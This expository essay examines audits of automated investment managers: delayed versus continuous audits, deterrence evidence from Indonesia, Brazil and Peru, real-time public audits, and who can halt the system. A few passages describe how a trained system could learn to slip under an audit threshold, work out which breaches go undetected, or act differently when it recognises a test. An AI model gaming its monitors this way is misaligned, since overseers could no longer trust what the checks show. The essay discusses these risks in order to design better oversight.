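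For factories and pipelines, auditors can also ask the manager to record forecasts that can be checked before the investment's results are known, such as the construction cost, the opening date and the first year's output. If a factory costs twice the forecast and opens two years late, auditors have useful evidence long before they know whether it was worth building. The evidence is incomplete, because a manager may be good at forecasting construction costs and bad at forecasting what customers will pay 15 years later.

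A fund may also replace its software before auditors can judge it. If it retrains the automated manager every six months, even a version with an information ratio of 0.5 will have an expected t of only 0.35 by the time it is replaced. The combined record over 16 years would cover 32 versions, and a high t would show that they had done well on average, but the current one could still be poor. Auditors can partly address this by running several versions on the same past data, if the fund has kept the old versions and their inputs. But a new version may have been trained on that data, which would make it look better than it is.

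## Whether the prospect of a later audit changes conduct now

Auditors who report a year late can't stop a trade, but someone who expects their report may make choices that prevent it. The third premise of the argument against late audit denies this, holding that the prospect of a late report does not change the manager's conduct. But the people who build the software, decide how thoroughly to test it and choose when to switch it off may lose money or their jobs over what auditors find. The prospect of an audit may therefore change their decisions, even if it has no effect on the software itself, which has no career to protect.

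### What a delayed penalty is worth

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison of expected gains and losses, an approach that goes back to a 1968 paper by Gary Becker. People refrain from misconduct if

gain < chance of detection × chance that the sanction still reaches them × sanction ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here t is the delay in years and r is the yearly discount rate. At 10%, a loss of $110 in a year weighs as much as a loss of $100 today. An 18-month delay divides the sanction's weight by 1.1^1.5, or about 1.15, which reduces it by only about 13%.

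Suppose an executive at the firm that runs a fund's automated manager can earn a $100,000 bonus by skipping the tests of a new version. Auditors have a 30% chance of finding out, and she would then lose $1 million in repaid bonuses and future earnings.

| Circumstances | Expected sanction in today's money |
|---|---|
| Immediate sanction | $300,000 |
| Sanction after 18 months | $260,000 |
| After 18 months, with a 60% chance that she has left and is out of reach | $104,000 |
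| After 18 months, if she can pay only $300,000 | $78,000 |
| After 18 months, with both problems | $31,000 |

With the delay alone, the expected sanction is still far above the bonus. The chance that she will leave lowers it almost to the bonus, and her inability to pay lowers it below the bonus. Immediate publication would raise the expected sanction by about 15%, while doubling the chance of detection would double it.

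A delayed audit deters executives less, mainly because some leave before it is finished. If 20% of executives move beyond the reach of penalties each year, 28% will have done so after 18 months, which weakens the threat about twice as much as the discounting of later penalties does. Samruk-Kazyna appointed a new head in 2026, so the government's assessment of its management will partly concern decisions made under his predecessor.

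Some people discount the future much more steeply than 10% a year. At 30%, the 18-month delay makes the sanction count for about a third less, and a minister who faces an election in the spring may ignore anything due in the summer. For financial penalties, a simple remedy is to charge interest from the date of the misconduct.

The prospect of an audit can directly deter only faults that people choose to commit. Nobody can refrain from a fault they don't know about, so the prospect of an audit prevents accidental faults only if it makes people look for them, for example because an executive who skips the tests can be punished. This matters for automated managers because their most expensive faults may be ones that nobody intended.

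### Fixed dates and surprise inspections

A yearly audit is predictable as well as late. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out when predictability is a disadvantage. In their model, a firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. Quality is either high or low. It tends to persist but can change at any time, and effort makes high quality more likely. A regulator commits in advance to the best inspection policy that keeps the firm working at full effort. Each inspection costs a fixed amount and reveals the firm's current quality to everyone.

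If the regulator cares mainly about effort, surprise inspections are best, with the same chance of a visit every day. With a fixed date, the firm has little reason to try just after an inspection, because its quality may change again before anyone looks. It can wait and improve shortly before the next one, which the researchers call "window dressing". To motivate the firm throughout the year with fixed dates, the regulator would have to schedule inspections close together and pay for more of them.

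If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better. If inspections arrive at random but average one a year, there is an 8% chance that the next will come within a month of the last, when there is little new to learn, and a 14% chance that it will take more than two years. Varas and colleagues give the example of American aircraft, which get one type of safety check every 400 to 600 flight hours, while restaurant hygiene inspectors typically arrive unannounced.

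When both purposes matter, the best policy combines fixed and random inspections. A recently inspected firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length without inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest into a pool from which it picks firms to inspect at random. Varas and colleagues assume that fines matter less than reputation. They expect that direct financial incentives would make it easier to get firms to put in effort, which would favour inspections on fixed dates.

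These inspections reveal only the current state of the firm, whereas auditors can often find old misconduct in stored records. When past misconduct can still be found, the case for surprise audits is weaker and depends more on what good work achieves. Suppose a manager earns a fee for as long as a project lasts, and the owner ends the project if an inspection reveals any past neglect. If the manager's job is to achieve a breakthrough that completes the project, a neglectful manager takes longer to succeed and will probably still be running the project on a fixed inspection date, so announcing the date is the cheapest way to deter neglect.

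If the job is to prevent a breakdown, such as a default, a distant inspection is a weak threat because neglect may destroy the project first. Random inspections, which could come at any time, then deter neglect better for the same cost. If effort affects neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns, fixed and random dates work equally well, provided each inspection reliably reveals past neglect. Where evidence of neglect is patchy, a second inspection soon after the first will probably find nothing new, so it helps to space inspections out. Fixed dates can then be best even for preventing breakdowns, unless neglect makes a breakdown much more likely.

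For a fund manager, keeping the fund within its risk limits mostly means preventing breakdowns, which favours surprise checks, while developing a new mine is closer to seeking a breakthrough. The comparison is loose because a fund does not close after one good investment.

### How waiting can strengthen a threat

Late information can even improve incentives, as Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 for partners who see only imperfect signs of each other's effort. The partners can keep each other working by threatening to end the partnership after bad signs, but they will sometimes end it because of bad luck, and both then lose.

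A simplified example with one manager shows why waiting helps. In any month, a careful manager has a 10% chance of a bad sign and a careless one has a 50% chance. Carelessness saves the manager $1 million a month. If the owner penalizes every bad sign as it appears, the penalty must be at least $2.5 million to deter carelessness, because carelessness raises the chance of a penalty by 40 percentage points. A careful manager would still pay that penalty about one month in ten, an average of $250,000 a month.

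Now suppose that nobody sees the signs until the end of the second month, and that the owner imposes a penalty only if both are bad. Both are bad 1% of the time for a careful manager, and 5% of the time for a manager who is careless in one of the months. The penalty must therefore be $25 million. Unjust penalties still cost $250,000 on average, but that total now covers two months, so waiting halves the monthly cost.

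The manager must not see the first month's sign early. If that sign were good, the penalty could no longer apply, and the manager could be careless in the second month without risk.

Waiting for a third month would reduce the cost of unjust penalties by two-thirds, but the penalty would have to rise to $250 million, which would not deter a firm that has less than that to lose. Waiting also does not limit damage from a fault that is already occurring. Auditors of an automated manager could test it every day, intervene at once in serious cases and keep routine results from the operating firm until the yearly report. This would preserve only part of the advantage of waiting, because each intervention would reveal something about what the tests detect.

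### Roads on Java

The economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of an approaching audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of an audit. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction began that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit the project and present its findings at an open village meeting.

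Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. He compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village claimed to have spent. About 28% of the spending was missing in villages with the normal chance of an audit, and about 19% where the audit was certain.

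This is direct evidence against the third premise, at least for people. The officials stole less while they were building, even though the full findings would come later. But missing spending fell by only about a third, although the chance of an audit rose 25-fold. Olken attributes this partly to the auditors finding mostly procedural violations, which seldom led to punishment. In the deterrence formula, the chance of a sanction was therefore much lower than the 100% chance of an audit.

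Officials also adapted: in villages that expected an audit, project officials' relatives were more likely to get jobs on the project. Nepotism was harder for auditors to prove than missing gravel, and an audit that covers only some kinds of misconduct can lead people to switch to others.

### Mayors in Brazil

Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003. The auditors examined how local officials had spent federal money in recent years and published their reports. Because the lottery could draw the same municipality twice, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan could compare municipalities audited for the first time with those that had been audited before in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018).

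A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action, such as a prosecution or a police crackdown, 20% more likely. According to a model of politicians' choices, most of the reduction came from their greater fear of legal and other consequences outside elections, rather than from voters replacing corrupt mayors.

The Brazilian and Indonesian studies measured different things, so the much smaller Brazilian figure is not directly comparable. Olken compared the effect of a guaranteed audit with that of an unlikely one. In Brazil, all the municipalities took part in the same lottery, so the 8% is the additional effect of having been audited and seen what followed, beyond any deterrent effect the lottery already had on everyone.

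Both studies concern deliberate theft and related abuses, so they provide little evidence on whether audits improve honest but poor investment decisions. Conditions for deterrence were also unusually good, since villagers knew the officials personally and Brazilian mayors could face prosecution.

### Continuous audits in the laboratory

Gonzalez (2012), in *When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?*, compared continuous with periodic audits, which neither field study did. He ran two experiments in which participants had repeated chances to gain from misreporting. He also varied whether a person or a computer detected the fraud, and who or what delivered the findings.

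Continuous auditing made fraud seem harder than periodic auditing did when the true chance of detection was high, and easier when it was low. One explanation is that people learn an audit's weaknesses from prompt results. Suppose the tests catch 5% of violations. After ten violations, there is a 60% chance that none has been caught, and an employee under a continuous audit may conclude within days that the tests don't cover this kind of violation. Under a yearly audit, the employee could not draw that conclusion until the audit was over.

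Gonzalez found no corresponding difference in how often participants committed fraud. He suspected that his neutral instructions, which avoided words such as "fraud" and "dishonesty", had made cheating too easy to justify. That may be right, but he proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

Later reports of this research are less consistent. Barr-Pulliam (2019), in *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality on the incidence*, describes later work by Gonzalez and Vicky Hoffman as showing that managers commit more fraud where a continuous audit is a weak deterrent. By the same account, fraud was lowest when a computer found the discrepancy and a person raised it face to face. The dissertation had also found moderate evidence that people felt more uncomfortable when a person delivered the findings.

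Barr-Pulliam also asked 188 internal auditors to assess a fictional vice president who could manipulate earnings to get a bonus. They thought manipulation least likely if the auditors tested continuously and kept their advisory work separate from their audits. However, the experiment measured only what auditors expect managers to do.

Eulerich, López Kasper and Sofla (2024) found in *The Effects of Continuous Auditing and COVID-19 on Employees’ Likelihood of Complying* that continuous auditing had no significant overall effect on the discounts salespeople chose in an experiment. They asked 125 sales professionals what discount they would give a customer on a coffee machine worth 3,500 euros or dollars. Company rules prohibited discounts above 50%. Some participants read that internal auditors checked discounts automatically every day, and others read that the auditors took samples from time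 to time.

The effect seemed to depend on personality and on whether the fictional company was in a crisis. Under continuous audit in a crisis, less conscientious participants broke the rules more and highly conscientious ones broke them less. Eulerich and colleagues excluded 79 of the 204 records, many because participants had misread the scenario, and not all of these combined effects held when they put the failed responses back. They also mention that continuous auditing had substantially reduced excessive discounts at the real wholesaler on which they based the case. That observation may be more informative than the hypothetical discounts because real employees can lose their jobs, although it had no control group.

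### A retracted experiment on caution

Frequent checks might also discourage worthwhile risks, but the experiment that people often cite for this is no longer valid evidence. Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler (2008), in *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring*, reported on 72 experienced managers. Continuous monitoring supposedly made those with short-term incentives manipulate earnings less, but also made managers less willing to continue a risky but viable project.

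*The Accounting Review* retracted the article in 2015, after Bentley University investigated James Hunton, its former accounting professor, and found him guilty of misconduct. According to Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of Misconduct*, the association, which publishes the journal, retracted 25 articles and part of another, and found no evidence that his co-authors knew of the misconduct.

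A follow-up, *Continuous monitoring and the status quo effect* (Hunton, Libby and colleagues, 2010), had seemed to explain the result. In it, 61 managers judged a fictitious colleague's decisions and supposedly thought that leaving an investment unchanged was the easiest choice to defend. Retraction Watch reports that the journal retracted this paper too, in November 2015. According to the notice, Hunton had collected the data and nobody could independently confirm they were valid. Erasmus University Rotterdam's online repository has shown the abstract without a retraction notice, so readers can easily mistake the study for sound research.

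The retractions don't show that continuous monitoring is harmless to initiative, so evidence on that question has to come from other research, such as the experiment by Schedlinsky, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) in *The effect of process monitoring on beyond-the-job process improvements*. Students had to work out hidden colour codes in a game based on Mastermind, with at most 12 guesses per code. The researchers gave them a method that always needed exactly 12, which left room for better but riskier methods. A camera filmed the screens of about half the students for an observer. Separately, the researchers told about half that it was extremely important not to exceed the limit.

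| Average for each group | Not watched | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses saved on the best try, no warning about errors | 2.32 | 3.22 |
| Guesses saved on the best try, with the warning | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| Failed codes, no warning about errors | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| Failed codes, with the warning | 1.07 | 0.82 |

When nobody had stressed errors, students experimented more if they were watched, apparently because they wanted to look clever. They failed more codes than unwatched students and solved hardly any more in total. When errors had been stressed, watching made no real difference to how much students experimented.

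The evidence is modest. Schedlinsky and colleagues analysed data from 107 students, and their standard test of whether the warning changed the effect of monitoring gave a weak result (one-tailed p = 0.098). A test designed around the exact pattern they had predicted gave a stronger one. The observer also had no power over the students' pay or future.

They contrast their results with a 2011 field study by Campbell and others, in which employees could depart from company guidelines but each departure generated a report. Employees experimented less where supervisors followed up these reports strictly. In both studies, how errors were treated seems to have mattered at least as much as being watched. A fund that wants the people running its automated manager to try improvements would therefore have to respond differently to an alarm caused by a reasonable experiment that failed than to one caused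 by a breach of the mandate.

### Sanctions on the people who run the system

All of this evidence concerns people, so it applies to an automated manager most directly through its operator, the firm or public department that installs it, sets its limits and can switch it off. An operator that expects an audit has reasons to test new versions, keep records and respond to warnings. If the operator does these things, the prospect of a later audit changes how the manager behaves now, even though the software has no information about the audit.

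A financial penalty can deter a private operator only up to the amount it can pay. In the earlier example, a fault in a $1 trillion fund cost $10 million a trading day. If the operator were liable for those losses, 20 days of them could use up $200 million in assets. An operator with no more than that would then have no further financial reason to look for the fault, because it could not pay a larger penalty.

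The fund could improve matters by delaying part of the operator's fee. If it owed the operator $100 million a year and held back half of each year's fee for three years, it would soon hold $150 million, which it could keep if auditors found serious negligence. The money would still be there even if every responsible executive had left. The delay would also give the operator a stake in the audit's outcome and a reason to dispute the findings.

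Fines make little sense if a state department runs the system, because the state would be paying itself. Sanctions then have to fall on individuals, through dismissal, lost promotion or personal liability. These can fail for reasons unrelated to delay, as when an appeals court ruled for the two supervisors in the Michigan case. Responsibility is even harder to assign when one company supplies the AI model, another adapts it for investing and the fund writes the mandate. Each can blame the others unless their contracts specify who must test what.

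Penalties on operators also bring back the problem of excessive caution. An operator that loses its fee whenever auditors find a mistake, but gains little when the fund does well, may restrict the system to investments that are easy to defend. Officials can become similarly cautious if auditors examine their decisions while the officials are still making them.

### Findings that change the mandate or the next training run

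An audit can change what the software does without deterring anyone. Suppose auditors find that an automated manager regularly overpays for unlisted companies when only one buyer's valuation is available. The fund can amend the mandate to require two valuations, or when the developers next train the model, they can use the bad purchases as examples of what to avoid.

The simple argument against late audit leaves out the possibility that somebody corrects the manager after the audit. Its third premise is only that the manager doesn't respond to the *prospect* of a report. Such a manager will still behave differently after somebody rewrites its rules. The correction can't undo the past year's losses, but if a fault costing $2.5 billion a year would otherwise have run for another five years, it saves $12.5 billion.

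Late findings are useful here only if they still apply to the version in use and somebody is obliged to act on them. They must also be specific. Developers can't train on a conclusion that governance was inadequate, but 300 purchases marked as justified or unjustified, with reasons, could be quite useful.

Continuous auditing supplies examples sooner and in much larger numbers, but many of them may be wrong. In the earlier illustration, fewer than 2% of the alarms were genuine. If developers trained the manager to avoid everything that set off an alarm, it would mostly learn to avoid harmless trades. Somebody has to investigate the alarms first, which uses up some of the time that automation saved.

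Training can also make the audit less informative. If developers penalise the system for each order that the auditors' module flags above 4.5% of the portfolio, the system may learn to stop at 4.4% and buy shares in another company with almost identical risks. The module would then flag fewer orders, but the fund would be no safer. Officials in the Indonesian villages responded in a similar way, stealing less material but giving more jobs to relatives. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some of their tests out of the training data and using them only to check the trained system.

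### A system that anticipates the audit

Software can also respond to a future audit, but only if it has information that an audit is coming, its decisions depend on predicted consequences, and the audit's consequences count in whatever it learned to maximise. An ordinary trading program that forecasts prices and calculates order sizes meets none of these conditions, so it would place the same orders whether or not an audit was coming.

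Developers can train an automated manager to respond to later audits through reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and receives numerical rewards. They could subtract a penalty whenever an audit finds a breach. Many such systems multiply the weight of rewards and penalties by a discount factor just below 1 for each step of delay. With a decision every minute and a factor of 0.99999, a penalty that arrives 18 months later keeps only 0.04% of its weight. For a person who discounts at 10% a year, it would keep 87%, and matching that would require a factor of about 0.9999998.

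Delay could therefore matter far more for software than for people, but developers don't have to reproduce it in training. Once auditors have linked a breach to a particular order, developers can apply the penalty at the moment of that order when they train the next version. If the system doesn't learn during operation, a penalty that arrives between training runs has no effect until the next run, whether the auditors report after a minute or a year.

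If the system does learn during operation, immediate alarms have a disadvantage. A manager that receives the result of every test could discover which breaches go undetected, as Gonzalez's participants may have done, but it would have thousands of attempts to learn from instead of ten. The auditors should then send their alarms to people and keep the alarms out of the data the manager learns from.

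A system based on a large language model might respond to the prospect of an audit without special training. It has probably processed many texts about audits, and it could find the audit date in the documents it reads for its work. It is hard to predict from the system's design whether this would make its investments more careful, change only its written explanations, or have no effect.

A fund could use a version of Olken's experiment to test whether the prospect of an audit changes its software's decisions. It could run several hundred copies of the same system on the same past market data, tell half of them that auditors will examine every decision, and compare the two groups' breaches, risk and returns. This would cost far less than Olken's experiment, which involved digging up roads, but it would be less reliable because AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. If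 the two groups made the same decisions, the fund would have some evidence that the third premise is true of the software, and it would have to rely on the operator's fear of the audit and on corrections afterwards.

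## When national audit offices audit decisions still in progress

If people behave better when they expect an audit, a national audit office could also try a real-time audit, which reports on their work while they can still change it. The audit could examine how people decide whether to install an automated manager, what its mandate contains and how much money it controls, because those decisions can take months or years. It would not stop a trade that the manager completes in a second.

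### How the practice spread

Israel's national audit office has audited in real time since the 1970s. Yitzhak Nebenzahl, who headed the office as state comptroller, described the practice at the 1977 congress in Peru that adopted the Lima Declaration. According to Rabin and Peled, his examples included power plants, where his office had warned of risks from poor planning. He admitted that auditors could not always say how to fix what they found, but he thought airing the problem was useful.

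INTOSAI did not explicitly recognise the practice until 2013, when it revised ISSAI 100, its standard on the basic principles of public auditing. Paragraph 23 of the current version, *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), includes "real-time audits of projects or other matters" in the work that audit offices may do. It does not define these audits, and national law still determines whether an office has the power to conduct them.

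Crises helped spread real-time auditing. In 2008 the US Congress approved a $700 billion rescue programme for the financial system and ordered the Government Accountability Office to report on it every two months. Herr's *Real-time Auditing* describes similar work on the 2009 economic stimulus, when the office's teams tracked spending in 16 states and reported every 60 days. The pandemic relief act of 2020 led the office to issue 117 reports within 18 months, about one every five days. By then, the government had carried out a third of their 209 recommendations.

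Those figures show that officials responded, but not how much money the audits saved. Jamaica's auditor general, however, credited real-time audits of pandemic relief with preventing $245 million in unjustified payments. (Rabin and Peled do not specify whether these were Jamaican or American dollars, and one American dollar was worth about 150 Jamaican dollars.) She added that such payments are unlikely to be recovered later.

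### Influence on an unfinished decision

Rabin and Peled discuss four objections to real-time audit, the most basic being that it turns the auditor into a co-manager. In June 1987 Israel's comptroller published a scathing report on how the government had made decisions about the Lavi fighter aircraft, then under development. The government was due to decide the project's fate later that year and cancelled it two months after the report. The Lavi already had opponents in Israel and had caused a dispute with the United States, so nobody can say how much the report contributed. But the comptroller had clearly tried to influence a decision that belonged to ministers.

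In 2015, Colombia's Constitutional Court split over a decree that allowed the comptroller general to issue warnings about operations still in progress. According to Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 09* (2015), the majority struck this power down because warnings affected unfinished decisions and so amounted to co-administration. The majority also noted that the comptroller would audit the same operations again after they ended. Two dissenting judges replied that warnings aren't binding and don't tell officials how to spend the money.

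The dissenters seem right that influence alone is not co-management. A report on last year's spending also influences next year's decisions, and few people object to that. But their reply does not address the second audit of the same operation.

Colombia later amended its constitution to allow such warnings again. In a 2020 ruling published by Rama Judicial, the country's judicial branch, the court found that the lawmakers behind the amendment had considered existing audits insufficient. *Decreto 0403 de 2020* (2020) restricts the warnings to exceptional cases, rules out co-administration, and requires the comptroller to use information technology to track spending in real time.

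Other countries set different limits on auditing decisions in progress. French auditors stay out of such decisions because they regard intervening as a breach of the separation of powers. Germany's Federal Court of Auditors can examine a decision with financial consequences immediately after officials make it, but does not do so earlier. China's audit law gives auditors the power to stop ongoing transactions that violate state rules.

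The German rule would suit an automated manager quite well. Auditors could examine a new mandate after the fund's board approves it but before the software starts to trade under it. The board would have made the choice without the auditors, and it could still correct a mistake cheaply.

### Political retaliation

Real-time audits concern matters still in the news, which gives politicians more reason to attack the auditor and may make the public doubt the auditor's neutrality. In 2017, a group of Israeli legislators introduced a bill to forbid the comptroller from interfering in decisions that audited bodies were still making. One of them, Bezalel Smotrich, argued that the comptroller was mixing audit with control. Several ministers defeated the bill.

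Two years later parliament elected a comptroller, Matanyahu Engelman, who promised to leave decisions to the decision-makers. But in October 2020, while the pandemic was still going on, he sent parliament an interim report on the government's handling of it.

Italy's government has limited audits of decisions still in progress. From 2020 the Court of Auditors could examine major economic recovery plans while officials were carrying them out. Sambucci (2023) explains that the court had to report any serious irregularities or unjustified delays immediately to the responsible administration, which could hold its managers liable. Grieco (2023) describes how the government removed projects under the EU-funded recovery plan from this control in 2023. The parliamentary committees that approved the change also extended a legal shield for officials, according to ANSA's *Via libera alla stretta sui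 controlli della Corte dei Conti* (2023).

An Italian law of 7 January 2026 introduced a new form of concurrent control "on request". *Compatibilità costituzionale della delega al riordino della Corte dei conti* (Sportoletti, 2026) quotes a senator who wanted Italy's Court of Audit to guide officials before any damage occurs, instead of demanding huge sums from them years later. Sportoletti, who works at the court, asks whether the reform is compatible with the court's independence. Auditors who have to wait for a request can't choose which decisions to examine, and the officials with the most to hide are the least likely to request an audit.

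Supporters of real-time audit argue that it can also increase trust. Congress ordered the American audits partly because voters worried about such large, hurried spending. Rabin and Peled give examples on both sides but do not measure public trust. The Israeli and Italian cases show that politicians may retaliate, but not that the public thinks less of the auditors.

### Hesitant officials and Peru's concurrent control

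Officials who fear criticism may postpone necessary decisions until the auditors have reported. They also have to answer the auditors' questions when a new programme most needs their attention. Israel's 2018 guidelines therefore instruct auditors not to delay the audited body's work or halt programmes. It is hard to tell from an instruction whether officials hesitate less, but Peru has used a similar kind of audit often enough for researchers to look for effects.

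Peru's national audit office began its "concurrent control" in 2017 with reconstruction projects after severe flooding. Auditors examine a public investment at several milestones. They have up to two working days to plan and five to examine each milestone, and the body running the project then has 45 days to make corrections. The office completed 224 of these audits in 2018 and more than 16,000 in 2024.

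Two evaluations of the programme reached different conclusions. The audit office summarised its own evaluation in *Assessing the Impact of SAI Peru’s Concurrent Control Model*, published in INTOSAI Journal. *Control Concurrente en la Inversión Pública* (Cruzado, León and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Institute of Peruvian Studies, compared audited projects with similar unaudited ones in a sample of 71,245.

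| | Audit office's evaluation | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2018 to August 2023 | 2018 to 2024 |
| Costs | Fell 5.5% a year with concurrent control, rose 6.0% without any control | Rose more with concurrent control in projects above 10.5 million soles (about $2.7 million), no significant effect below |
| Financial progress | 29.2 percentage points higher | About 5 points higher in national projects, 7 in regional and 34 in local |
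| Claims that the audits caused the difference? | Yes | No |

The evaluations disagree about whether costs rose or fell. Cruzado and colleagues are right to avoid a causal claim, because only 5.4% of the projects had a concurrent audit, and these were much larger than the rest. Among national projects, the audited ones cost 171 million soles on average and the others cost 32 million. Large projects may overrun more often for reasons the researchers could not observe. The audits also add some costs directly, since the audited bodies pay the audit office a share of each project's value, originally up to 2% and now 0.6%.

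The higher financial progress is weak evidence against paralysis. Financial progress means money spent as a share of the project's updated cost, so it does not measure how much has been built. A project that never starts also has few milestones to audit, so audited projects could look more advanced even if the audits had no effect.

The officials interviewed were mostly critical. In some regional and local bodies, up to a third of the technical staff worked on answering the auditors. The "real-time" reports often arrived after the milestone, when a correction would have meant delay or extra cost. Some interviewees thought the audit office was producing more reports to look productive. Many reports went unanswered. Cruzado and colleagues attribute this to the reports not being binding, but elsewhere they say the rules make them binding.

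They also suggest that a current audit report could have the opposite effect, by giving an honest official a reason to refuse when a contractor or a political superior pushes them to break the rules.

### Judging before the result is known

Auditors who start early have less evidence. The French Court of Accounts worries about using poorly established facts to criticise temporary situations. Herr, who favours real-time audits, also warns that teams may form negative judgements too quickly after limited contact with the people they audit.

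The strength of this objection depends on what the auditors are asking. Shortly before the Gulf War of 1991, Israel's comptroller examined the country's preparations for a chemical attack and found that the production and distribution of gas masks were too slow. The security services then ran a special operation to speed up both. The comptroller could compare the number of masks with the number of people without waiting for an attack. The Lavi report similarly examined how the government had made its decisions, which auditors could establish before anyone knew how the aircraft would perform in service.

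Israel's 2018 guidelines make post-audit the rule and real-time audit the exception. Before making an exception, auditors must consider whether they know enough about the subject to conduct a substantive audit. Even under time pressure, they must use their normal methods and respect the rights of the audited body.

### Live data feeds in 2025 and 2026

Live data could give auditors more evidence early, but recent accounts contain more plans than results. Kalaintzis writes in *Harnessing Real-Time Analytics for Public Accountability* that audit offices could cut the audit cycle "from months to minutes" by connecting to banking, procurement, customs and tax systems. Software would score each transaction for risk and send the most suspicious to human auditors. He also warns of false alarms and hidden gaps in the data.

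Greece's Court of Audit is both an audit office and a court. Its new information system was designed to digitise archives, remove names from rulings and suggest relevant case law to judges. These functions may speed up the court's own work, but they don't test government payments as they occur.

Cruzado and colleagues recommend a platform that would link Peru's audit office to the government's procurement, public works and financial systems. It is still a proposal, so Peru's 16,000 audits a year do not rely on a single live feed.

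Ferry, Midgley and Ahrens (2025), in *Auditing, the State and Democracy in a “New” Machine Age of Digitalization*, examined why digital auditing had progressed slowly at the United Kingdom's National Audit Office, which other researchers had described as a digital innovator. They conducted 30 interviews in 2021 and 2022, observed the office's work and read its documents. The office lacked some of the capacity it needed to use the new tools, and government bodies were not always able or willing to let it audit digitally. It also had to fit its findings into established forms of reporting.

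A government could avoid part of this problem if the law creating an automated fund also gave the audit office access to the fund's data. That would be easier than negotiating access to dozens of old systems. The office would still need people who could interpret the data.

### When auditors judge their own advice

The Colombian court's point about the second audit applies even if auditors never give orders. Suppose a fund's board plans to let its automated manager buy unlisted companies. The national audit office examines the plan in real time and recommends requiring two independent valuations for each purchase, and the board adds this rule to the mandate. Over the next two years, both valuers rely on the same optimistic industry forecast, and the fund overpays by $3 billion.

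The audit office then has to audit the purchases. If it blames the board, the directors can reply that they followed its advice, and if it blames the rule, it is criticising its own work. It might also conclude that nobody could have foreseen the problem, but readers would have no way to tell whether it was protecting itself. Auditors call this a self-review problem, and it damages their credibility even when they are scrupulous.

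Silence can cause the same problem. If the auditors had reviewed the plan without objecting, the board could say that they had let it pass. The auditors might answer that they had checked only how the software was bought, but they would need a published record from the time to prove it.

The office could assign the later audit to different staff, which would remove some personal embarrassment, but both reports would still carry the office's name. An audit office from another country could review the later work. Auditors could also limit their early reports to facts, for example that the fund obtains only one valuation, and leave the choice of remedy to the board. They would then share less blame for a bad remedy, though officials might find the report less useful.

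A mistaken approval does more harm when decisions are automated, because software applies a bad rule every time it is relevant, whereas an official who follows bad advice on a purchase gets only that purchase wrong.

Training can also create a self-review problem. If developers train the next version of the manager on purchases that the auditors have marked as justified or unjustified, it will tend to learn the auditors' mistakes along with their good judgement. The auditors would then probably rate it highly. Testing it on marked purchases kept out of the training data would not expose the mistakes, because the same auditors would have marked those too. Someone else would have to judge a sample independently.

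### When the audited party is software

The objection about hesitation is weakest when software makes the decisions. An ordinary trading program does not postpone an order for fear of criticism, and it can't resent the auditors or feel micromanaged, reactions Herr warns about. The fund could also copy the program's records to the auditors automatically, so staff would spend less time answering requests than their counterparts in Peru.

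The people responsible for the software can still hesitate. An operator that expects a critical report next month might delay an update that fixes a fault, or restrict the manager to government bonds until the auditors leave. The fund would keep trading on time, but decisions about the software would slow down.

Thin evidence is also less of a problem when auditors check for breaches of the mandate, because a complete record of a trade can exist as soon as the manager makes it. It is still a problem when they assess investment judgment, because a one-year trial would usually be too short to tell skill from luck.

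The co-manager objection may become stronger when the manager is automated. A minister can read a warning and ignore it, which is why the dissenting judges in Colombia saw no interference. If a fund programs its manager to avoid every trade the auditors flag, the auditors' test becomes a trading rule, and the auditors help run the fund. Automatic halts raise the same problem.

Political retaliation depends very little on whether a person or software places the orders. Under INTOSAI's standard, every public audit involves an auditor, intended users of the report and a responsible party, which may be an individual or an organisation. Software is neither, so the minister who approved the mandate and the board that supervises the automated manager still have to answer for it. They could resent a critical report before an election as much as ministers have in the past.

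Real-time audit is also far too slow to check individual trades. Peruvian auditors may spend seven working days on one milestone. That is usually nine calendar days, in which an automated manager that decides every minute makes 12,960 decisions.

A real-time audit is better suited to the decision to hand the money over to an automated manager. Rabin and Peled recommend one when an action is of great public importance, serious harm is likely without the audit, a later audit could not repair that harm, and the risk to the auditors' independence is not too high. Giving software control of a $1 trillion fund would probably meet the first three conditions. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how much advice the auditors give.

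A 2009 Israeli law required a two-year trial of the country's biometric identity database. The comptroller audited the trial while it was running, so that the agencies could correct mistakes before the full launch, and found that they had not considered alternatives enough. A government could similarly let the automated manager run $10 billion for a year and require an audit report before transferring the other $990 billion. By then the auditors could determine whether the trading limits worked, whether staff could switch the system off, and whether the board had seriously considered keeping human managers.

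## Who can stop the manager between audits

A trial can show that staff are able to switch off an automated manager, but someone still has to do it when something goes wrong. The fourth premise of the argument against late audit is that nothing else restrains the manager between reports. Stock markets are a good place to test this premise, because brokers have long let software send orders without a person approving each one, and regulators have investigated some of the accidents in detail.

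### Detecting, deciding and halting

Before a faulty manager stops, something has to detect the fault, somebody has to decide what to do, and the system has to halt. Each step adds delay, and the delay formula for yearly audits covers only detection.

Suppose an embedded audit module alerts a fund's internal auditors at two in the morning, one minute after a fault starts. Only the head of investment has the authority to stop trading, and she doesn't see the message until eight hours later. Switching the system off takes another five minutes. An automated manager that makes one decision a minute will have made 486 decisions by then. Raising the alarm within a second would have prevented one of those decisions, while giving a duty officer the authority to stop the manager would have prevented 470, even if the officer had taken ten minutes to decide.

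Continuous auditing shortens only the time it takes to detect a problem. An alarm doesn't constrain the manager if the people who receive it can't act on it or don't recognise it as an alarm.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

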